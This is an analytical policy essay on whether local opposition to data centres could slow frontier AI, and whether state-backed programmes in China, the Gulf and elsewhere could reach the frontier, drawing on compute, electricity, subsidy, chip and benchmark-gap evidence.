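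Capabilities have kept rising too. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

These figures don't reflect recent opposition, because frontier models train in data centres that developers planned years earlier. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that it can take more than four years from buying land to delivering a data centre, so any effect of the June 2026 moratoria on compute would come mostly from 2028 on. The figures also can't show how fast the frontier would have moved without opposition.

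A simple calculation helps show how much obstruction it would take to slow AI progress. Suppose that total compute would otherwise double every year, and that social and resource limits always delay a tenth of capacity by a year. On any given date, that tenth would be only half as large as planned, so total compute would be 0.9 + 0.05 = 95% of the plan. The industry would therefore reach each level of compute 12 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.9 months late.

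| Capacity affected | What happens to it | Total compared with plan | Months behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Opens a year late | 95% | 0.9 |
| 10% | Nobody builds it | 90% | 1.8 |
| 50% | Opens a year late | 75% | 5 |
| 50% | Nobody builds it | 50% | 12 |

In every row, compute falls behind and then grows as fast as before. Limits would have to affect a rising share of projects to keep slowing compute growth.

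Relae's count suggests that US project cancellations would total 7 to 12 gigawatts if they continued for a year at the third quarter's rate. With 50 gigawatts still expected in 2027, that is roughly an eighth to a fifth of what developers would otherwise build, which would put compute two to four months behind. This estimate assumes that developers would have finished every cancelled project and that nobody builds a substitute in another county or abroad. Both assumptions are too pessimistic, so the true delay is probably only weeks.

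A smaller total supply of compute also needn't affect everyone equally. The richest developers can outbid other users for what remains, which would protect frontier progress. MacCarthy and Klaus instead expect scarce compute to make training so expensive that companies give up their race and use their chips to serve paying customers. In that case, frontier progress could slow even while total compute grew. Their argument holds only if customers are content with existing models and each company trusts its rivals to slow down too. November's record score provides little evidence of either.

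### Local nuisance or national brake

Knuhtsen and colleagues treat most opposition as a nuisance that competent firms can work around. They say protesters often kill speculative plans but rarely stop a well-financed project, though they can delay it by months. Research on other disputes over AI suggests something similar. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which workers, residents and campaigners made demands of those who develop or use AI, and found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. They chose well-documented cases from many fields, including education and policing, so the pattern is only suggestive for data centres, although a moratorium is almost by definition reversible.

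The nuisance view is weak because developers can route around a county only if another county will take the project. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause. As more places refuse projects, developers will crowd into the remaining ones, where their demands on the grid may provoke the same reaction. Abbott's audit suggests that this can happen even in a state that had courted the industry with tax breaks.

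Opposition has also only just reached national politics. Some incoming leaders of the House Democrats have urged a national moratorium on new data centres, and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Senator Ed Markey expects technology executives to face many subpoenas, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the party is divided, and *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the Democratic senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins" when New York announced its pause. President Trump, whose administration has been speeding up permits, could veto a moratorium, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

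Even a national moratorium would take time to affect frontier AI development. If it stopped only new projects, the roughly 25 gigawatts of capacity already at an advanced stage and planned for 2027 could still open, and the shortfall would begin in 2028.

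## What government backing can supply

Premise 2 is that governments elsewhere can outspend the leaders or remove the limits that slow them. A government can offer a developer money, electricity, land with quick permits, data, and a guaranteed customer. Each of these eases a different limit, but none produces advanced chips, so a state can provide all of them and still have too few chips for its data centres.

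### Money

State money matters most when private investors lose confidence, as many did in November 2026. China's government has long subsidized industries it wants to grow. In *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate the cost at about 4% of GDP a year. In an economy of about $19 trillion, that is roughly $750 billion, more than even the high projections for combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026.

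But that money supports a long list of industries, and Beijing's dedicated AI funds are far smaller. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The latest national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to invest over many years. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on US-China rivalry, estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and calls the American advantage in capital "overwhelming".

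Much Chinese support reaches firms as tax relief, cheap loans or cheap land rather than through a fund. This support is also growing. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) finds that Beijing is extending its industrial policy across all layers of production, including frontier technologies. China could probably match American spending if its leaders made AI the top budget priority, but they haven't done so yet.

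The Gulf states have small populations and very large sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). One of these funds backs G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, but much Gulf money goes to American developers. MGX, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, was among the first investors in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025. Such investment can keep frontier development going when American lenders hesitate. However, it does this by easing a funding limit on developers that already lead, and the investor still faces the same permit disputes and power shortages as everyone else in the venture.

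### Electricity

China's electricity supply is the best evidence for premise 2. In 2025 the country added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity, about twice Germany's total capacity, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). American developers added 53 gigawatts, their most since 2002, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

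| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Solar power within that | 315 GW | about 27 GW |
| Additions in 2026 | about 270 GW by the end of October | 86 GW planned for the full year |
| Installed data-centre capacity | 31.9 GW | 53.7 GW |

The difference in new generation is larger than the first row shows. The American figure includes 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, according to NAM's *U.S. Electric Generating Capacity Expected to Reach Record High in 2026* (2026). The Chinese total appears to leave batteries out, since solar, wind, coal and gas account for nearly all of it. Excluding batteries, China added about 14 times as much capacity as the United States. The American plans for 2026 may also be optimistic, since developers planned 64 gigawatts for 2025 (EIA, 2025) and finished 53.

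China is also building power plants that run at night. It added about 93 gigawatts of coal and gas capacity in 2025, 75% more than in 2024, according to Newswav's *China's renewable energy boom sets new record in 2025* (2026). American developers plan to add only 6.3 gigawatts of gas capacity in 2026 and, according to Maize (2026), no new coal or nuclear plants.

China's generating capacity overstates the electricity it can use, though. Total capacity reached 4.16 terawatts by the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But over the first ten months of the year, the average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, 214 fewer than a year before, and large producers' output rose by only 1.8%. Average hours fell partly because solar panels, a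 growing share of capacity, run for fewer hours than coal plants.

Even the growth in output could power a lot of AI. China generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so growth of 1.8% adds about 20 gigawatts of continuous power. That could supply about twenty sites the size of the biggest AI data centre operating today, although factories, cars and air conditioners will also use some of it.

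The state directs some of this electricity to AI on favourable terms. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) describes a wider effort to offer data centres cheaper power from wind, solar and batteries. In May 2026 a project in Zhongwei, in the north-west, began sending solar power directly to data centres. It has 500 megawatts of panels, with 1.5 gigawatts of wind power planned, according to a photo caption in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (Xie, 2026).

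Cheap power helps most with running AI for customers. Xie argues that models are becoming commodities, so developers will compete on price and the country with the cheapest electricity will have the advantage. That may prove true of the market for existing models, but cheap power matters less at the frontier because energy is a small share of the cost of developing a frontier model.

Plentiful electricity can also compensate for poor chips, up to a point. JPMorganChase finds that Huawei's largest systems approach the performance of the best hardware on paper but use electricity less efficiently. That is easier to tolerate where electricity is plentiful, but Huawei still has to make enough of the systems. The last row of the table suggests that electricity alone achieves little, since China built far more power plants than the United States but has only about 60% as much data-centre capacity.

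### Land and permits

Quick approval removes the limit American developers complain about most after power. JPMorganChase credits China with an advantage in everything around the servers, including buildings, water and grid connections. The IMF economists used China's land registry to price subsidised land, one of the policy instruments they covered. China's local governments control the supply of land and want projects that match Beijing's priorities, so a developer that one city turns down can probably find another that will offer a discount.

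This eagerness leads to waste. *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, a NewsDay column by the same economists, lists duplicated effort among the losses, because local governments compete to subsidise the same industries. An American county's refusal may delay a useful data centre, but a Chinese city may approve one that nobody needs in order to please its superiors.

### Data and lax enforcement

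Angela Zhang, a law professor, argues that authoritarian rule is itself an advantage in AI. Project Syndicate published her article in September 2024, and The Strategist also ran it under the title *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*. She writes that surveillance creates demand for facial recognition, and that the firms that supply it gain access to government data. UAE firms have trained models on anonymised health records from hospitals. China and the UAE have privacy and copyright laws, but she says they enforce them loosely when the national goal is to promote AI. She adds that their governments can direct money through state companies and sovereign wealth funds, and concludes that no democracy could copy the UAE's approach.

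Zhang doesn't measure how lax the enforcement is or how much it helps. The benefit looks small for copyright, since even Anthropic's settlement with authors cost the company little compared with its compute. Privacy may matter more, because hospital records are useful and American developers can't simply take them. But frontier language models learn largely from public text and code, which developers under either kind of government can collect. Zhang also credited the UAE with unrestricted access to chips, although the United States had required export licences for the most advanced ones since October 2023.

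Her claim about police data has better support. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A firm that wins a police contract gets to work with police video. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The firm can then use the footage, or an algorithm it trained on it, in a product for shops.

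A police contract also brings money, prestige and political connections, any of which might make a firm more inventive. To isolate the effect of data, the economists compared firms that won data-rich contracts with firms that won data-scarce ones. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median area, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They then counted the software products each firm registered before and after its first police contract.

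Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% over their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups' output had not been diverging before they won the contracts. The result held when the economists excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where connections might matter most, and when they included only firms whose first contract came from outside their home province.

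Their estimates also show that firms with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products over the same three years. This figure is a less reliable measure of the contracts' effect, because firms that win contracts may have been about to expand anyway. Taken at face value, though, it implies that winning any contract raised commercial software output about three times as much as the additional data did, so a government with little video could provide most of the benefit just by being a customer.

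### Guaranteed demand

A guaranteed customer lowers the risk of investing, which eases the limit on capital. In China, some of the government's demand comes from fear of protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined the contracts with records of political unrest. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control* reports 9,267 such events between 2014 and 2020. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and a bigger technology budget, so the economists also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software, and found the same pattern.

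The purchases seem to have curbed unrest. Weather that tends to bring people onto the streets led to less unrest where the police already had more of the technology. The suppliers also benefited. Two years after its first police contract in an area with above-average unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and was three times as likely to have begun exporting. Firms without contracts showed no sign of losing out.

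Neither study is a good guide to frontier models, because both measure innovation by counting registered products. A shopping-centre version of an existing face-matching system counts as one. A firm could release dozens of such products without advancing the best AI, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *AI-tocracy* that the new products are generally "micro-inventions".

The firms were also tiny by frontier standards. Those that won government contracts had an average capitalisation of about $23 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so a contract with one police department could transform a firm's prospects. The police also own the best collection of street video in China, while no government has comparable control over the text and code that language models need. Beraja and colleagues suggest that health records and satellite data might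 work like police video. That could give state-backed developers an edge in medicine or mapping, but this would fall far short of leadership in AI generally.

The effect of guaranteed demand on frontier developers depends on what the state wants to buy. JPMorganChase describes China's policy as pushing AI into as many industries as possible instead of concentrating support at the frontier. Customers in those industries want models that are cheap and good enough. Their payments could finance more ambitious research, but developers could equally conclude from this demand that the most ambitious research isn't worth paying for.

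### Where the subsidies go

Governments also waste money on the wrong firms. Companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose their direct subsidies since 2007, and the total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) sorted these subsidies by purpose and compared them with each firm's productivity, or how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. Less productive firms tended to receive more, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Subsidies labelled for research or new equipment did no better than the rest.

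SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a summary from Stanford University, reports that subsidies were associated with higher employment in the year firms received them. The extra jobs disappeared a year later, possibly because firms had hired people to qualify. A company's size was the best predictor of its subsidies.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, and they can't rule out that officials chose firms already in decline. Their data also end in 2018, five years before DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded, and cover only listed companies, which tend to be older and larger. Research on small Chinese technology firms is mixed. They cite two evaluations of the same government innovation fund, one of which found more patents and exports among recipients, while the other found no effect on patenting or survival.

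In the IMF paper, Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that industrial policy lowers productivity across China's whole economy by about 1.2%, because it draws labour and capital away from firms that would use them better and towards favoured ones. They recommend that China scale back industrial policy.

These findings are a better argument against industrial policy than against premise 2, because a policy can make a country poorer and still build the industry it targets. A separate IMF analysis, which EACCNY republished, uses a model of several countries and finds that employment, productivity and output all rise in the targeted industries while other industries shrink. *Picking winners in China* (Howell, 2017) similarly found that subsidies promoted innovation in China's high-technology industries but reduced the recipients' economic performance. A government that thinks its security depends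 on frontier AI might accept those losses.

Idle data centres are a more serious problem for the premise. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be unused, and blames the country's limited access to advanced servers. The figure is rough and old, from a March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review. But if JPMorganChase is right about the cause, the state had supplied land, buildings and power, much of which was useless without enough chips. Chinese suppliers have since filled at least one large hall. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in Zhengzhou that began operating in summer 2026.

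### Washington's own support

The US government now does many of the same things. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The Department of Energy has offered land for AI data centres at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, under which the department is combining its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data to train AI for research. This resembles the data sharing that Beraja and colleagues studied, though it involves laboratory records rather than street video.

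The US government is also a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies hardly depend on the government's business, since $200 million would pay for only about two days of Anthropic's compute at the rate of autumn 2026. JPMorganChase lists Stargate among American policies, although private and foreign investors are paying for it. The bank considers American regulation more favourable to innovation than China's on balance, despite the lawsuits and moratoria.

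Government backing and looser constraints therefore don't always go together. The United States backs AI heavily but leaves most decisions about land to states and counties. China also backs AI and faces less difficulty with land and power, but its developers can't buy the best chips. The UAE has money and can approve a site quickly, but it needs American permission to equip it with advanced hardware.

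This narrows premise 2. A rival government's support makes a difference only where it can do something the leading country's government cannot. On the evidence so far, that means adding power plants quickly and overruling local objections. The US government can speed up federal permits and lend federal land, but a developer in New York with every federal approval would still have to wait for the state to finish its environmental study.

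## Whether government-backed programmes can reach the frontier

Premise 3 is that programmes backed by rival governments can reach the frontier. China is the only rival that comes close. Its best models trail the best publicly available American models by two to ten months, depending on the tests and how the gap is measured. But a developer can stay three months behind for years without ever producing the world's best model. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every model that has topped its Capabilities Index since 2023.

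### Measuring China's gap

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models reached the same levels on Epoch AI's index an average of seven months after American models, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones and finds that open-weight models lag by an average of four months. This is a reasonable proxy for the national gap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out closed Chinese models.

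The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer gap. It tested DeepSeek's leading model on a suite of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

The most recent comparison of open-weight and closed models is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when its weights were published. He uses the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a model of the same level. By 3 December the lag had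 grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. If Kimi is dated from its unveiling on 23 October instead, it was 52 days behind.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which compares current models by combining ten evaluations of coding, science, professional work and other skills. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's model a score of 55, the fourth highest at the time. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder. A Chinese company can therefore already beat some leading American developers, though not the best of them.

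Two further estimates cover narrower skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind on METR's measure, the length of software task a model can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
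| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of software tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, hacking | November 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

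### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. Developers can practise on public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but can't prepare for questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. If that is right, estimates based on public benchmarks understate the lag.

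Followers are also stronger in some subjects than others. In July 2026, British and American government testers asked Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

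*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier model never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. The weakness didn't last long. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the new model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, even after Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training.

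The lag is also hard to measure because scores jump from one model to the next, so a follower's score rarely equals any leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways around this. An analyst can measure from the release of the next leading model above the follower's level, which understates the lag, or from the next one below, which overstates it. scaling01 prefers the third way, which is to fit smooth lines to both sets of models and measure the distance between the lines.

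Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models at four months, which corresponds to 8 points on the index. But at the 14 points a year that it gives for the frontier, 8 points take almost seven months. The difference may be partly because the frontier moved faster than usual in 2026. The rest probably comes from measuring the lag from a leading model that had already passed the follower's level, which Raschka's method also does.

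News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it look small. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference from Stanford University's annual AI report. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% figure for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports about 3% in October. These are differences in test scores, and a small difference can take months to close. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi's score of 337 is 8% below Claude Fable 5.2's 368, yet Kimi is three months behind. Scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum on a test, so the percentage can shrink without the follower catching up. For this reason, SemiAnalysis's *Are open models catching up* judges each era of models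 by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

Mozilla's figures are the strongest argument for expecting China to catch up. The length of task that open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up around August 2027. But developers who are behind improve faster partly because they can copy better models, and they lose that advantage as they catch up.

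All of these estimates use public models, but American developers have stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026 and released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Anyone who relies on public releases therefore dates that level of ability two months late. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that both companies now have models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, which would offset some of this difference, but they have much less compute to build them with. The true gap is probably several months longer than Raschka's 93 days.

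### Why chips are the limit

China is still short of advanced chips, even though Beijing can supply money and electricity. Manufacturing is a bigger problem than design, since Huawei's largest systems already approach the best hardware on paper. Factories print circuits with light, and the finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines instead. These machines can print fine features by exposing a layer several times, but the extra steps take time and ruin more chips.

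AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked close to the processor. Without it, a fast processor sits idle waiting for data. South Korean and American companies make nearly all of this memory, and China cannot yet produce it at scale. In December 2024 the United States added this memory to its export controls, which already covered the best chips and the equipment to make them.

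Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which found that Huawei's output would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage would halve if Nvidia's output doubled and Huawei's stayed level, so the fall doesn't mean that Huawei will make fewer chips. The comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers, but it also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

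Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which estimates that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. An Epoch AI survey of large AI machines in 2025 found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China, though it covered only a minority of the world's machines. Anthropic cites another study's estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

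Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in these numbers. But others agree that the American lead comes from compute. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, credits American developers' advantage in compute with keeping their models a step ahead, though it says the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also named scarce compute as a main constraint.

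If compute alone determined progress, and both countries' compute doubled every seven months, as the largest site's does, China would trail the United States by roughly 7 × log₂(5) ≈ 16 months with a fifth of American compute, or 7 × log₂(11) ≈ 24 months with an eleventh. The measured gap is three to eight months, so Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways. They have skilled researchers who use compute efficiently, and they can skip experiments that American companies have already run. They also copy American models and use American chips outside China.

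A conflict that disrupted the chip trade would probably not help China catch up. China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the semiconductor supply chain, according to Epoch AI research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Foreign chips and copied models

American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance have used this gap to train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Other chips reach China illegally. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Stewart reports that trade data suggest smugglers also moved about $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia.

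These sums are large for smuggling but modest for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so the chips sent through Malaysia might fill one. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000 chips. Smuggling can give one or two Chinese developers enough chips for a good training site, but it does little to change the national ratio.

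Distillation needs far less hardware. Anthropic says Chinese developers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and that this gives them abilities close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves companies from building their own data pipelines. OpenAI and Google have also complained about the practice. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many months of progress developers gain from distillation, and it credits Chinese developers with their own innovations too. Distillation probably accounts for a substantial part of their progress, but nobody outside those companies can say how much.

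This dependence weakens premise 3. A developer that learns from American models and rents American chips can stay close to the frontier only while it has access to both, and it would have less to work with if the leader stopped.

### Anthropic's two scenarios and Ding's reply

Anthropic believes that the US government could considerably widen the American lead over China. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the government has stopped most smuggling, restricted Chinese access to foreign data centres and made distillation harder. American models are then 12–24 months ahead, and China doesn't match an American advance of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government has left these channels open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

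The reasoning is that a lead in compute compounds because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI systems that help with research will speed up this cycle. The calculation above would also suggest a lead of roughly 12–24 months if Chinese developers had to rely on their own compute. But that lead depends on enforcement, which has so far been poor. Nearly seven months after the paper appeared, Raschka's measure puts the gap at three months, much closer to the second scenario.

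Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI.

| Assumption Ding attributes to Anthropic | His objection |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI will arrive in two years, so the decisive period is short | In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected it in 2026 or 2027 |
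| New abilities will spread almost immediately | Electricity took decades to transform armed forces |
| If its models are nearly as good, China will win on adoption | Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate |
| Only two outcomes are possible | American and Chinese AI are already intertwined; the US company Perplexity offers a Moonshot model |
| China's government would get first access to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos | This has some validity, but China's rules on reporting software flaws are ambiguous |
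| Chinese developers depend on distillation | Anthropic's broad language could harm American developers, and it has itself settled a case over pirated books |
| A close race discourages safety | A theoretical model finds that additional competitors sometimes reduce the danger |

Most of these objections concern the use of AI or its political effects, so they don't bear on premise 3. The objection about distillation does, but Ding challenges Anthropic's standing to complain and doesn't show that Chinese developers could manage without copying. He also doesn't dispute the figures for Huawei and Nvidia.

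His objection about timing is more important. Ding has argued elsewhere that export controls might speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and encourage supply chains that future controls can't reach. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, these effects could outweigh the benefit of a temporary lead. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that there is little evidence its efforts will challenge the American lead. Anthropic has the better case for the next two years, since nobody can build a new lithography industry that quickly, but its evidence is much less relevant to the mid-2030s.

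### The Gulf

The Gulf states have money and electricity but no frontier developer of their own. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Its largest project is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would draw nearly five times as much power as the largest site operating in mid-2026. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, plans to spend more than $100 billion and aims for 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

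The Abu Dhabi plan called for only a first stage of 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus, by the end of 2026. This stage is part of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that the Emirati company G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would give G42 about a fifth of the chips the UAE imported and American companies the rest. Humain is also seeking American tenants. In November 2025 Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to develop a 500-megawatt site with Humain.

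The US government decides how many advanced American chips Gulf companies can buy. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for the power use of a large cluster, 35,000 chips need roughly 45–65 megawatts, about 1% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's power capacity. The UAE also agreed to limit its cooperation with China as part of its arrangement with the United States.

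The Gulf is also exposed to war. In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. A five-gigawatt campus would concentrate far more hardware in one place, within range of Iranian missiles and drones.

The Gulf programmes are therefore better evidence that American companies could move frontier development abroad than that Gulf states could reach the frontier independently. If opposition to data centres kept growing in the United States, OpenAI could train its models in Abu Dhabi, where it would not need approval from county zoning boards. But the UAE could do little to continue this work if Washington decided to restrain frontier AI, because Washington could withhold the chips and direct the American companies that use them.

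### Smaller national programmes

Governments elsewhere have set less ambitious goals or fallen well short of the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey reviewed programmes in several countries and concluded that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier capability. The top 50 models in the index they cite all come from those two countries.

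| Programme | Main elements | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Goal of €200 billion in investment; four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips; electricity at about twice American prices |
| India | Sarvam models for Indian languages; a supercomputer financed by the UAE | Foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and compute as a fallback | Global supply chains |
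| Kenya | Data centres that run on geothermal power | Foreign partners, platforms and hardware |

Europe plans five sites of 100,000 chips each, which together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2 has now. SpaceX intends to expand Colossus 2 to a million. The European sites would also belong to separate consortia, so no single developer could easily use them all for one model.

Frontier costs are rising too fast for most governments to keep up with. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and a single run will probably cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Matching an older model keeps getting cheaper, so a determined state can still match last year's models. Switzerland has done something similar. A public consortium there trained a national model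 on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla notes, published the training data and code as well as the weights.

Many governments would be satisfied with that, since they mainly want AI that another country can't switch off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Most foreign customers didn't get the more widely used one back until 1 July. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

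Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries access to GPS, so Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou, although both were expensive and duplicated a system that already worked. American controls could push governments to back their own AI in the same way. But the AI frontier keeps moving, unlike the fixed standard a navigation system has to reach, so a programme that took ten years would produce an obsolete model. About 70% of the national AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many of them are not very independent.

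### Private firms in a state-backed system

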